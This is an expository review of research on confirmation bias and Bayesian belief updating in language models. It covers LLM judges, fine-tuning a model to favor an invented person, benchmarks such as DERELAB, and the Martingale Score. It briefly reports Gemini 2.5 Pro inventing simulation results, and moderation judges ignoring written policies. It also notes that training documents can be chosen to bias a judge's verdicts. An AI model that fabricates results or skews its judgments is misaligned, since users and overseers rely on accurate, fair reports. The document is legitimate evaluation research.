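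The gap was still there when models were told to judge rhetoric regardless of agreement. This weakens the defense that models might take the vague word "persuasive" to mean "easy to accept", since that reading doesn't fit the instruction. Models do seem to judge persuasion differently from people, though. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), they agreed only slightly with human judgments about whether real arguments had changed someone's mind.

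The defense is much stronger in the fact-checking task. Suppose a model gives the claim that vaccines cause autism a probability of 1 in 1,000. It then reads a document that is 50 times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. Its confidence should rise to about 5%, so it should still reject the claim. By this standard, the models that overrode the document most often may have been the best fact-checkers. OLMo, which did so only 19% of the time, would be the easiest to fool with a forged report.

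Whether overriding the document is a mistake depends on what the user wants to know. Someone asking whether vaccines are safe wants the model to use everything it knows. An editor checking whether a summary of a vaccine article matches its source wants the model to consider only what the source says. Similarly, a history teacher can reasonably take marks off an essay for a false conclusion, but a model asked to grade only structure and style should not.

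People can often agree on how good an argument is while disagreeing about its conclusion. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* to evaluate reasoning on questions with no answer key, such as whether utilitarianism is true. They collected 951 critiques of philosophical and political positions and scored them by hand for correctness, strength and several other qualities.

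One of their examples is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Two critiques conclude that this derivation fails, but only one gives a good reason. It objects that the moral claim is hidden in the premise that all her beliefs are true, and the raters gave it nearly full marks. The other objects that the premise about what Aunt Dahlia believes already contains an "ought". The raters gave it almost nothing, because reporting somebody's moral belief is not making a moral claim.

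Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the bad critique 0.9 out of 1 for strength and full marks for correctness. It may have done so because it agreed with the critique's conclusion or because it was careless, which is closer to Cooper and colleagues' explanation. They also found that models built to reason at length before answering weren't typically any better at rating the critiques.

### Training a model to like someone who doesn't exist

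The truth-tracking defense is hard to test with real subjects, because most claims a model has learned to believe are true. In the harmful and false categories, the version a model believes also usually contains "not", so models might simply prefer denials. To avoid both problems, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik. They fine-tuned one copy of OLMo-3-7B on 1,002 documents praising Anvik and another on 836 criticizing Anvik.

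After the praise, the model's score for the bare sentence "Soriel Anvik is honest" rose from 1 to 6, and its score for a strong argument against Anvik fell from 7 to 1. After the criticism, its score for "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" rose from 1 to 7, and its score for "Soriel Anvik is compassionate" fell from 7 to 1.

The average changes were much smaller. With some of the instructions, bare positive claims gained about 1.2 points after the praise, and strong negative arguments lost about 1.1. After the criticism, bare negative claims gained about 1.3 points and bare positive ones lost about 1.7. The most dramatic examples may also be partly due to unstable ratings. Before the fine-tuning, the claim that Anvik is compassionate scored 7 and the claim that Anvik is honest scored 1, although neither claim had any support.

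Zahraei and colleagues call the effect symmetric, which is clear for its direction but not for its size. They trained the admiring copy by adding a small set of adjustable numbers to the model, and went through the documents 40 times. For the hostile copy, they retrained the whole model and went through the documents 500 times. The sizes of the two effects therefore aren't directly comparable.

Even so, the experiment shows that changing what a model has learned about a subject can change how it rates arguments about it. A general preference for denials can't explain this, because the admiring copy gave higher scores to positive statements. Accuracy can't explain it either, because there are no facts about Anvik to get right.

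The models may have formed their beliefs reasonably. The admiring copy had read a thousand favorable documents and nothing else about Anvik, so a good opinion was a fair conclusion. But that opinion also raised its scores for sentences that gave no reason to share it. If a judge gives higher scores to whatever it already believes, the reliability of its scores depends on its training, and whoever chooses the training documents can influence its verdicts. For instance, a company could fine-tune a judge on its own press releases, and the judge could then prefer arguments in the company's favor.

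The experiment also doesn't settle the dispute about fact-checking. Models that misuse a belief when grading rhetoric may still be right to use a well-founded belief when someone asks what is true. To settle the dispute, researchers would need claims whose truth they know, documents whose reliability they control, and a measure of the model's confidence before it reads each document. They could then check whether the model gives the document too little weight, instead of counting every disagreement with the document as prejudice.

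### Where the gap grows during training

Tulu 3's developers trained it in three stages and kept a copy from each, so Zahraei and colleagues could see when the gap appeared. The model first learned to imitate example answers. The developers then used direct preference optimization (DPO), a kind of preference training that works from pairs of answers. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to math problems.

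Averaged over the four instructions, the gap on misinformation was 2.4 points after the imitation stage, 3.2 after DPO and 3.2 after reinforcement learning. On harmful claims, the gap was 1.9, 2.4 and 2.4 points at the same stages. So preference training with DPO widened an existing gap, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers didn't narrow it.

Zahraei and colleagues attribute the gap to the training data rather than the training method, since it persisted through three different methods. But the data and the method both changed from one stage to the next, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Running DPO again on pairs of answers chosen to reward fair grading would be a better test.

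### Larger and newer models

Most of these models are small, and many of the rest are out of date. DeepSeek v3.2 is an exception. It is far larger than most of the others, but its 2.5-point gap on harmful claims was nearly the biggest, so size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. Nobody appears to have repeated the persuasiveness test on the strongest models of late 2026. Related tests suggest that better models do better on some tasks but still have trouble with others.

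More capable judges are less affected by superficial features such as the order and length of answers. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the weakest of eight judges changed 32% of its verdicts when two answers swapped places, compared with 12% to 15% for versions of MiniMax, a stronger model. The stronger judges were also less likely to prefer an answer because it was padded. However, a model could be unaffected by order and length and still favor conclusions it agrees with.

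Logic puzzles test this more directly. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, gave 14 models short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. In one, the premises were that all flowers need water and that roses need water, and the conclusion was that roses are flowers. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, was right every time when logic and plausibility matched, and 98.6% of the time when they conflicted. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, was right 82% and 35% of the time.

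The result for Gemini is good evidence that a capable model can set its beliefs aside when a task has exact rules. The result for Llama is weaker evidence about belief than it seems. Poddar and colleagues counted conclusions with made-up words as unbelievable, which left few believable ones. Based on their counts, a program with no beliefs that called every argument invalid would score 78% when logic and plausibility agreed and 26% when they conflicted, a gap of 52 points. Llama came close to doing this, since it recognized only 16% of the valid arguments as valid.

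Moral questions have no such rules, and the one relevant result on them suggests the opposite. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models argue both sides of moral dilemmas and other contested questions. GPT-5-chat, an OpenAI model, then compared each model's arguments for the side it believed with its arguments for the other side. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the writer's view as better, especially for clarity and relevance. If it shared the writers' views, it was favoring arguments it disagreed with. But Carro and colleagues didn't measure GPT-5-chat's views, so it may have agreed with the arguments it preferred.

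The clearest evidence that newer models still have this problem comes from content moderation. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 LLM judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which have both since been replaced by newer models. Each judge classified users' requests as safe or unsafe under a written policy. Some policies departed from the standards developers usually train into their models. For example, one declared any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. On one set of requests, applying the unusual policies correctly would have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5% on average.

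Tracking the truth doesn't justify this, because the judges only have to apply the policy, not believe it. A general inability to follow instructions doesn't explain it either. When Alloula and colleagues used a policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, most of the judges classified every request correctly. The Claude models were among the exceptions, misclassifying at least 15% of the requests that were dangerous but unrelated to ball sports. Developers may have intended some of this resistance, since they might not want a few lines of text to make a safety judge label self-harm as harmless.

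Alloula and colleagues then kept the unusual policies but removed any mention of safety and replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2". The judges changed more than twice as many verdicts as before, but still fewer than the policies required.

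## How do language models change their minds when evidence is weak, mixed or contrary?

A model that rates a study unfairly may still change its mind by the right amount, as many people do. The obvious test is to repeat the 1979 death-penalty experiment on models, with the before-and-after measurements and control group it lacked. Nobody seems to have published such a test, in which models with opposed leanings would read the same two conflicting studies and their changes in belief would be compared with those of models that read nothing relevant.

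Two experiments come fairly close. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) reruns experiments first done on people, but one of them varies who endorses a tax or education policy, how polarized the setting is and how important the issue is, so it tests the effect of political cues rather than conflicting studies. *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025) had copies of a model with opposed opinions discuss a statement. Instead of polarizing, the copies always ended up agreeing with the statement, because they accepted opinions in its favor almost every time, whatever they had thought at first. The same thing happened when the researchers negated the statement. The models therefore favored whatever statement they were given, not their own side, so a fair test has to ask about both a claim and its negation.

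Other experiments test parts of the question and find different kinds of results. Suppose a model is 80% confident that minimum wages cost jobs, and it reads a study whose results are three times as likely if they don't as if they do. Its confidence should fall to 57%. If it falls only to 70%, the model has updated too little, and if it falls to 30%, too much. If it rises to 85%, the model has moved the wrong way, as the Stanford students said they had. Researchers have used "confirmation bias" to mean both updating too little and moving the wrong way, but only the second would make opposed models polarize.

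### Facts about made-up objects

In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) ran the largest test of whether models resist contrary evidence. They wrote a program that generates conversations about rules with exceptions. In a simple conversation, the model is told that red objects are generally cubic, cubic objects are generally heavy, and an object called a kitylu is red. If asked whether the kitylu is heavy, it should answer yes. The program then adds a fact, such as that the kitylu isn't cubic, and asks again. The names are invented so that the model can't rely on memory, and its leaning comes entirely from its earlier answer.

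The program works out the correct answer ("yes", "no" or "unknown") after every new fact. Sadhu and colleagues then took the cases in which the model's previous answer was "yes", whether or not that was correct, and compared two accuracy rates:

bias gap = accuracy after supporting facts − accuracy after undermining facts

They tested nine models, one of them both with and without extended thinking, a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each model did "default" tasks, which use chains of general rules, as with the kitylu, and "inheritance" tasks, which use properties passed down from a category to its subcategories. Of the 19 combinations of model and task they could test, 17 had a statistically significant gap, though one of these gaps was less than one percentage point. The table gives some of the results.

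| Model | Default tasks: correct after supporting facts | Default tasks: correct after undermining facts | Gap, default (points) | Gap, inheritance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B, extended thinking | 88.1% | 87.3% | 1 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7% | 14.9% | 55 | 36 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 9 | 25 |

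These gaps show that models often fail to give up a conclusion when they should, but they don't show why. A program that always answered "yes" would have a gap of 100 points without meaningfully favoring its earlier conclusions, and GPT-5.1 came close to this. A model that simply repeats itself would also score well after supporting facts and badly after undermining ones. To separate these habits from a bias toward existing beliefs, researchers could look at cases where a new fact restores a conclusion the model has rejected, so the correct answer changes from "no" to "yes". Sadhu and colleagues' analysis leaves those cases out.

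Another problem is that Sadhu and colleagues' scoring expects "no" where many careful readers would answer "unknown". Learning that the kitylu isn't cubic removes the reason for thinking it heavy but doesn't show that it is light, yet their rules treat the conclusion as defeated. This may explain why GPT-5-mini was right after only 20% of undermining facts in default tasks, but kept its outdated first answer just 2% of the time when the correct answer changed between the start and the end. It seems to have dropped its first answer without switching to "no". In inheritance tasks, where a fact can explicitly rule out the property for a category, it was right after 99.7% of undermining facts.

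The same explanation doesn't apply to every model. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-32B do seem to have updated too little. In default tasks, GPT-5.1 kept an outdated first answer in 43% of such cases, and Qwen3-32B in 48%.

### Recognizing a weak point and keeping the conclusion

In default tasks, the models also had to say whether each new fact strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or made no difference. GPT-5-mini correctly labeled 95% of the weakening facts and Llama-3.1-70B labeled 85%, but they gave the correct new answer only 20% and 15% of the time. Sadhu and colleagues describe this as knowing the right answer but not giving it.

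The two responses can be consistent. A model can say that a fact weakens a conclusion and then answer "unknown". It could even say "yes" again if its confidence had dropped from 95% to 70%, since the conclusion would still be more likely than not. A yes-or-no question wouldn't detect that drop.

Question order also affects how accurately models label new facts. The models originally answered the question about the conclusion first, then labeled the new fact. When Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order for six models, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy at labeling undermining facts fell from 97% to 26%, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 80% to 41%. So before answering, these models hadn't recognized that the facts weakened the conclusion. Gemma had usually just changed its answer to "no", which made it easy to then choose the label "weakening". Most of the models also got worse at labeling supporting facts,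 so answering the main question first probably made them work through the chain of rules.

The bias gap remained when models labeled the facts before answering the main question instead of after. Gemma-4-31B's gap stayed at about 8 points, while Qwen3-32B's grew from 67 to 82. A mid-sized Gemma model with no gap in the default tasks now had a 26-point gap. GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.1-70B were not among the six models tested this way, so it is unclear whether they would still label facts so well without answering the main question first.

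Extended thinking made a much bigger difference. It raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy after undermining facts from 31% to 87%, though accuracy after supporting facts fell by about 10 points. The share of cases in which the model kept an outdated first answer fell from 48% to 3%. This is strong evidence that the standard version's failure to update wasn't due to a lack of ability, but it comes from a single model. GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers, yet it still had a large gap on default tasks, which may reflect the scoring problem or a real limit on what reasoning can fix.

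The benchmark also showed models updating too much. In the easier version of a task with branching categories, some new facts concerned a branch irrelevant to the question. Llama-3.1-8B switched to a wrong answer after 36% of these facts, compared with about 1% for GPT-5.1. The same Llama model also had the largest gap on inheritance tasks, at 48 points. Because it responded too little to relevant facts and too much to irrelevant ones, a measure of how often it changed its answer could have made its updating look about right.

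### When documents disagree

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported confirmation bias in language models in an early study, *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*. They asked eight models factual questions, such as who was chief scientist of Google DeepMind, and recorded each model's answer and explanation. They then had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting a different answer. To make sure the models' beliefs were fairly firm, they dropped questions on which a model changed its answer after rereading its own explanation.

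Earlier researchers had created contrary evidence by swapping names in existing text. One such passage called London the capital of the USA but still mentioned the Washington Monument. Models mostly ignored these incoherent passages, so they looked resistant to contrary evidence. Xie and colleagues found that models readily accepted a coherent contrary passage when it was their only evidence. When models also received a passage supporting their remembered answer, they tended to stick with that answer, which Xie and colleagues call a strong confirmation bias.

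A model that keeps its earlier answer after reading two equally convincing passages on opposite sides isn't necessarily biased. The passages cancel out, so if the model has to choose, it should give the answer it favored beforehand. It would be biased if it discounted the contrary passage when that passage was the better of the two. Accepting a lone contrary passage isn't clearly a mistake either. On one set of questions, mostly about obscure facts, GPT-4 answered only 51% correctly from memory and Llama2-7B only 24%, so it was reasonable for both to rely on a document over memory.

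Later tests found models less willing to accept a single document. In Zahraei and colleagues' fact-checking task, two of the models overrode the document about 90% of the time. But those documents supported well-known falsehoods, and a model should have a much stronger prior about those than about who produced a 1963 film. The difference in priors could explain both results without any change in how models weigh evidence.

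Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now well out of date, on a wider range of evidence. They took questions that came with a correct supporting passage and altered the passage in several ways. The table shows GPT-4o's results on science questions.

| What the model read with the question | Average stated confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
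| Nothing | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| The correct passage | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| About half of the correct passage | 94.8% | 82.0% |
| The correct passage plus sentences contradicting half of it | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| A passage contradicting the correct one throughout | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| The right answer, reached by a guess or a vague memory | 90.2% | 88.0% |
| A passage that belonged to another question | 86.1% | 70.0% |

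The passage with added contradictions is the closest thing here to mixed evidence. GPT-4o became almost as confident after reading it as after reading the correct passage alone. The extra confidence was justified, because accuracy rose by over 17 points and confidence by only about 5, though the same pattern in a person might look like biased assimilation. The correct sentences outnumbered the false ones two to one, and GPT-4o may also have had enough scientific knowledge to tell them apart. Kim and colleagues found that even adding as many false sentences as true ones made little difference.

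An irrelevant passage has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so a model that loses confidence after reading one is updating too much. GPT-4o's confidence fell by 6 points after irrelevant passages, and GPT-3.5's fell by 14, along with its accuracy. Passages from a completely different field did less harm than ones on a related subject.

The result for contradicting passages is harder to interpret, because Kim and colleagues recorded confidence in whatever answer the model gave, and that answer could change. GPT-4o's confidence fell by only 5 points, but that small drop could include complete reversals, such as going from 90% sure of one answer to 85% sure of another. On math word problems, GPT-3.5's confidence rose from 74% to 93% after it read misleading reasoning, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%, probably because it adopted the wrong answer in the passage. To measure an update, researchers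 have to ask for the probability of the same claim before and after the model reads the evidence.

Kim and colleagues also criticize the models for not becoming more confident when they should, or for gaining confidence from unreliable evidence. But it is hard to judge how confident a model should be, as the lucky guesses show. GPT-4o often adopted the guessed answer but stated slightly less confidence than it had with no evidence. A hint from someone who is guessing deserves some weight but not much trust. GPT-4o's resulting confidence of 90% was close to its 88% accuracy, and on these science questions it was better calibrated with guesses than with any other kind of evidence.

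In a separate task, all the passages gave the right answer, but some deserved more trust than others. One might cite a respected institution and another an anonymous post. The models stated more confidence after stronger evidence, but their token probabilities didn't show the same pattern, and stronger evidence didn't always improve accuracy. Whether the models appeared to respond to the strength of evidence therefore depended on how the researchers measured belief.

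### Statements with no single right reading

Most of these tests use evidence with a known meaning. Kucharski's *Introducing RoséBench* instead uses sentences that could be about either a rose or rosé wine spelled without the accent, such as "The rose color looked delicate rather than bold". The first list had 70 sentences written about the flower and 30 about the wine. Kucharski asked various models five times each how many were about wine. Some gave far higher counts than others, and those from GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were especially high.

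Kucharski then made a list with 10 clear sentences about flowers, 60 ambiguous ones about flowers and 30 ambiguous ones about wine. With the sentences in that order, many models answered about 30. The estimates were very different when Kucharski put the flower sentences last, and they varied widely when the order was random.

Kucharski meant 30 of the sentences to be about wine, but we can't treat 30 as the correct answer because a reader can't always tell the intended meaning from the words. We therefore can't say whether a model updated too much or too little on any one sentence. Changing the order of the sentences is still a useful test, because a reader with no reason to think the order means anything should reach the same total either way. If a model's total changes, something other than the sentences is affecting its interpretation.

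The early sentences may give the model a leaning, which it then uses to interpret the rest, as Fryer and colleagues' double counters do. But there are simpler explanations. Models may lose count in a long list, or take the grouping of similar sentences as a cue that they share a topic. RoséBench is an informal demonstration and can't distinguish between these explanations. A stronger version would test each sentence individually, once by itself and once after a run of sentences clearly about wine or flowers.

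### When breaking Bayes' rule gives better answers

When evidence has no agreed weight, researchers can ask the model for its own estimates and check whether it combines them correctly. In the Apple study *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) did this for several ways of having a model take in evidence. They measured how far each deviated from a Bayesian update, which they call the information processing gap. Some methods came close to Bayes' rule, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better results on the task than exact Bayesian calculation.

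A model can update less than its own probability estimates imply and still reach the right answer, because Bayes' rule is only as good as the numbers that go into it. Suppose a model is 80% confident in a claim and estimates that a new study's result is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule would raise its confidence to 92%. But if the study is weak and the real likelihood ratio is 1.2, the right answer is 83%, so a model that ignores its own estimate and answers 83% is correct. Chen and colleagues conclude that the probabilities the models supply don't describe the world well.

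Inconsistency with one's own estimates is therefore not enough to show bias. A consistency test can also miss confirmation bias, which is just as serious a problem. The two readers of minimum-wage studies each marked down the study they found unwelcome, but they multiplied their odds correctly and would have passed the test. A model whose leaning had already affected its likelihood ratios would pass too. To find this kind of bias, researchers need a likelihood ratio from a source other than the model or, failing that, ratios from two copies of the model with opposite leanings to compare.

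A model can also deviate from the correct probability because it started with a poor prior. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues gave models sequences of flips from biased coins. The models updated their probabilities broadly in line with Bayes' rule, and most of the error came from their poor initial guesses about the coin. Someone who looked only at the final probability might think such a model had ignored the flips, even though it had updated by about the right amount.

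Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, avoided both problems by giving the models the prior and everything needed to calculate the likelihoods. They invented worlds with eight kinds of protein and six possible laboratory tests, and told the models how often each kind would produce each result. As results came in, the models had to say which kind a hidden protein was likely to be. When newer models didn't write out their reasoning, they often identified the most likely kind but gave it too high or too low a probability. When they also chose the tests themselves, they gave the correct kind a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian program did.

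With reasoning turned on, the newer models came very close to the correct probabilities, and Gemma-4-31B did as well as the Bayesian program. In a harder version that needed a computer simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results when it couldn't run one, but did well once it could write and run code. So capable models can update correctly when told how strong the evidence is. These results don't show how well models judge that strength themselves, which is the step where a leaning would distort ordinary reading most.

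Filbry and colleagues also found that when they asked models for related probabilities in separate conversations, the answers usually broke basic rules of probability. Newer models were mostly consistent within one conversation. Researchers who measure a prior in one conversation and a posterior in another therefore risk mistaking this inconsistency for a change of mind. But if they measure both in the same conversation, the model may stick to its earlier answer, as many did in DERELAB. Researchers can run both versions and repeat the separate conversations often enough to average out the noise.

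### Too much weight on new data

Other studies disagree about whether models update their beliefs too much or too little. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models' actual belief changes with those expected under Bayes' rule. Larger models came closer to the rule, but the slope relating actual to expected changes was below 1 for every model, which suggests they updated too little. Noise could explain part of this, since random errors in estimating the expected changes also flatten the slope.

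*AutoDiscovery* (2025), which describes a system for open-ended scientific research, reports the opposite. In its example, a model with a strong prior belief read experimental evidence and its confidence dropped to 51%, almost complete uncertainty, as if it had no prior. Combining the prior and the evidence with an explicit Bayesian calculation gave 74%.

The most thorough evidence of overreaction comes from *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Five leading models looked for the best option in seven scientific problems, such as improving a protein or choosing ingredients for a chemical reaction. They proposed experiments in batches and received results from existing data after each batch. An LLM judge read the models' reasoning and estimated how likely the models thought each ingredient was to be in the best combination.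 Akke and colleagues also inferred beliefs from the experiments the models chose, and the two measures mostly agreed.

Akke and colleagues' tests included the Martingale Score, which is the slope from regressing changes in belief on starting beliefs. A positive slope suggests entrenchment and a negative one overreaction. But noise alone can make the slope negative through regression to the mean, which also complicates before-and-after comparisons in people, so even a perfect Bayesian can seem to overreact. Akke and colleagues corrected for this and still found overreaction in every model. The largest changes came after the first batch of results, when the models seem to have discarded most of their earlier beliefs in favor of a few noisy measurements.

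The pattern persisted when the researchers replaced chemical names with generic labels, and when they removed all the chemistry. This is evidence against overreaction happening only when a model has no useful knowledge of the subject. The pattern is also evidence against movement in the wrong direction, at least in this setting, because a model that became surer whenever the data contradicted it would tend to have a positive slope. DERELAB and Kim and colleagues' experiment couldn't have settled whether models move in the wrong direction, because a repeated "yes" doesn't show whether a model has become surer, and a confidence figure that switches from one answer to another doesn't track belief in either.

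The strength of the evidence may explain why some tests find too little updating and others too much. Akke and colleagues cite earlier research in which people drawing cards reacted too much to weak signals and too little to strong ones. Models also overreacted to the weak signals. DERELAB's new facts are meant to be decisive, while a first batch of laboratory results is weak evidence about very many options. The same model could therefore update too little on DERELAB's facts and too much on the laboratory results. To test this, researchers would have to vary the likelihood ratio from nearly 1 to very large within a single task.

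A poker experiment in Ilanyan and Jain's *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* supports the general idea that models don't adjust their updates enough to the strength of the evidence. Llama-3.1-70B's beliefs about an opponent's hand stayed slightly closer to what the cards alone implied than to what the cards and the opponent's betting implied together. The number of updates may also matter. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models' changes of belief followed Bayes' rule less closely as a game went on, so a model may do badly with twenty conflicting studies even if it handles two sensibly.

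## Do language models reason their way back to their first impression?

Language models that reason step by step usually end up further toward the side they first leaned to, even when they receive no new evidence. He and colleagues found this in 51 of 54 tests on models from 2024 and 2025. It is less clear how much of the drift is a mistake, because a model whose first guess was too cautious would be right to become surer as it thought. Results are mixed for models specially trained to reason.

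### A test without an answer key

He and colleagues test the martingale property across many questions at once, since a standard Bayesian's starting belief shouldn't predict how it will change. They record a model's belief before and after a stretch of reasoning, as a probability from 0 to 1, and fit a straight line:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × starting belief + error

The slope, β₁, is the Martingale Score. Suppose a model starts three questions at 20%, 50% and 80% and finishes them at 17%, 50% and 83%. The changes are −0.03, 0 and 0.03, so the slope is 0.1.

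The usual formula for such a slope shows why it should be zero for a Bayesian:

β₁ = covariance of starting belief and change / variance of starting belief

The covariance is the average of starting belief times change, minus the average starting belief times the average change. If the martingale property holds, the average change is zero for questions that started at 70%, or at any other level. Both parts of the covariance are then zero, so the slope is too. In a limited sample the slope will still differ from zero by chance, so He and colleagues test whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

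Some biases don't show up in the slope. If the model had finished at 23%, 53% and 83%, every belief would have risen by three points, so the slope would be zero and β₀ would capture all of the drift. A model whose reasoning moved it toward "yes" on every question could get a negative score, because the beliefs that started lowest would have the most room to rise.

### Reading a belief off a text

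The beliefs come from an LLM judge, GPT-4o in the main analysis. The judge receives the question and the whole chain of reasoning, divided into steps, and writes a probability next to each step. It is instructed to give its own view, as an independent observer, based on that step and the earlier ones. The number therefore measures how far the text would persuade a reader, which isn't quite the same as how confident the text sounds. A model that argued badly for a claim it had high confidence in would get a low number.

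Two people scored 20 and 18 problems in the same way as GPT-4o, the judge, and their scores had correlations of 0.88 and 0.72 with its scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Three other language models had correlations between 0.75 and 0.78, with the largest comparison covering almost 25,000 scores. This is good evidence that the belief scores aren't peculiar to GPT-4o. It is weaker evidence for the Martingale Score, which depends on small changes in belief from one step to the next. Two judges could agree that one text favors "yes" and another favors "no" but disagree about whether a particular paragraph shifted either belief by two points.

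### Forecasts, opinions and papers

Some of the questions asked for forecasts and came from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and Polymarket, where people bet on events. The outcomes became known only after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorized them. Other questions came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion they hold strongly and invite others to argue against it. For the rest, the model played an area chair at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and decided whether to accept a submitted paper after reading its abstract, reviews and rebuttals.

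He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, all since replaced by newer models. They ran each model with no system prompt (standing instructions that come before the question) and with each of two system prompts. The critical-thinking prompt told the model to consider that it might be wrong and to be very cautious about reinforcing its beliefs. The prior-conforming prompt told it to argue only for its existing belief and not even hint at the opposite view. The second prompt was partly a check on the method, since a measure of entrenchment should rise when researchers tell a model to stick to its belief.

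In the chain-of-thought runs, the model reasoned step by step, while in the debate runs, two copies of it argued opposite sides. Each way of reasoning has 54 scores, one for every combination of three kinds of question, six models and three prompts. Each score is based on more than 100 questions.

### Where the drift was strongest

Of the 51 positive chain-of-thought scores, 48 were statistically significant. He et al. report averages of 0.103 on contested opinions, 0.086 on paper review and 0.037 on forecasts. The averages in the table are new calculations from the individual scores they published.

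| Questions | Chain of thought, no system prompt | Chain of thought, critical-thinking prompt | Chain of thought, prior-conforming prompt | Debate, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.062 | −0.010 |
| Contested opinions | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.112 | 0.072 |
| Paper review | 0.086 | 0.087 | −0.002 | 0.143 |

The reported average for paper review matches the individual scores only if their signs are ignored. With the signs included, the average is 0.057. The difference comes from three negative scores, all under the prior-conforming prompt. Without that prompt, the average is still about 0.086, so the main finding still holds.

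Surprisingly, the only negative scores came from models told to be one-sided. These models may have argued for the same decision on nearly every paper, which would have shifted their judgments most on the papers where they started furthest from that decision. The published slopes aren't enough to confirm this.

The critical-thinking prompt helped a little on forecasts and hardly at all elsewhere. He et al. suggest that training already gives models most of the benefit of such prompts. Debate removed the drift on forecasts, but its average score on paper review was higher than in any chain-of-thought condition. A debate turn may also involve more reasoning than a paragraph of private reasoning, so scores per step aren't strictly comparable between the two.

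For every model and prompt, chain-of-thought scores were higher on contested opinions than on forecasts. This makes the problem harder to detect in practice, because contested opinions have no agreed correct answers to check against.

### Ten steps of reasoning

A score of 0.1 may seem small, but it describes one step, and a chain of reasoning has many. GPT-4o scored 0.067 on contested opinions without a system prompt. To see how this could add up, take the belief at which the fitted line predicts no change, −β₀/β₁, as the balance point. Any belief's distance from that point then grows by the same proportion at each step:

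distance after n steps = starting distance × (1 + β₁)ⁿ

Since 1.067¹⁰ is about 1.9, a belief's distance from the balance point nearly doubles in ten steps. If the balance point is 50%, a belief that starts at 60% ends at 69%, and one that starts at 70% ends at 88%. On forecasts, the same model without a system prompt scored only 0.0018, so a belief of 60% would still be 60% after ten steps.

The formula can't hold for every starting belief, because it would raise a belief of 80% to 107%. It also assumes that every step behaves like the average one, but most of the drift could happen in the first few paragraphs. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) studied a simpler case, in which a model repeatedly answers a question with its earlier answers in view. The model's beliefs drifted at first and then settled. If ordinary reasoning works the same way, ten steps would produce much less than a doubling.

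### A cautious first guess

The martingale property describes how a reasoner expects its own beliefs to change, while the Martingale Score measures how those beliefs actually change on a set of questions. The two match only if the starting beliefs are well calibrated.

Suppose a model starts at 70% on questions where the answer turns out to be yes 72% of the time, and at 30% on questions where it is yes 28% of the time. Good reasoning then moves it to 72% and 28%. Both changes make its beliefs more accurate, yet the score is 0.04/0.4, or 0.1, about the same as the average on contested opinions. The score is positive because the first guesses were slightly too close to 50% and the reasoning corrected them.

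In this study, the judge's starting estimates seem likely to be too close to 50%. An opening paragraph often does little more than restate the question, so the judge has no reason to move far from 50% until it reads the arguments. The instructions also ask the judge, GPT-4o, for a belief before the first step, when it can only give its own guess. If that guess usually leans the same way as the tested model's argument, but less strongly, the slope from there will be positive even if the tested model's belief never changed.

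Becoming more certain does not by itself produce a positive Martingale Score. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* shows that a Bayesian who learns something must, on average, become more certain. For example, someone who is 70% confident may have an even chance of ending at 90% or at 50%. The average stays at 70%, so the belief does not drift predictably. But the usual measure of uncertainty, the probability times one minus the probability, falls from 0.21 to an average of 0.17. The score is correctly not affected by this growth in confidence and detects only growth that can be predicted from the starting belief.

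### Errors in the starting belief

Random error in the judge's scores for starting beliefs pushes the slope down, through regression to the mean. Akke and colleagues, who corrected for this in their study of scientific experiments, worked out how far. For a perfect Bayesian, the measured slope would be

−(variance of the error) / (variance of the true starting beliefs + variance of the error)

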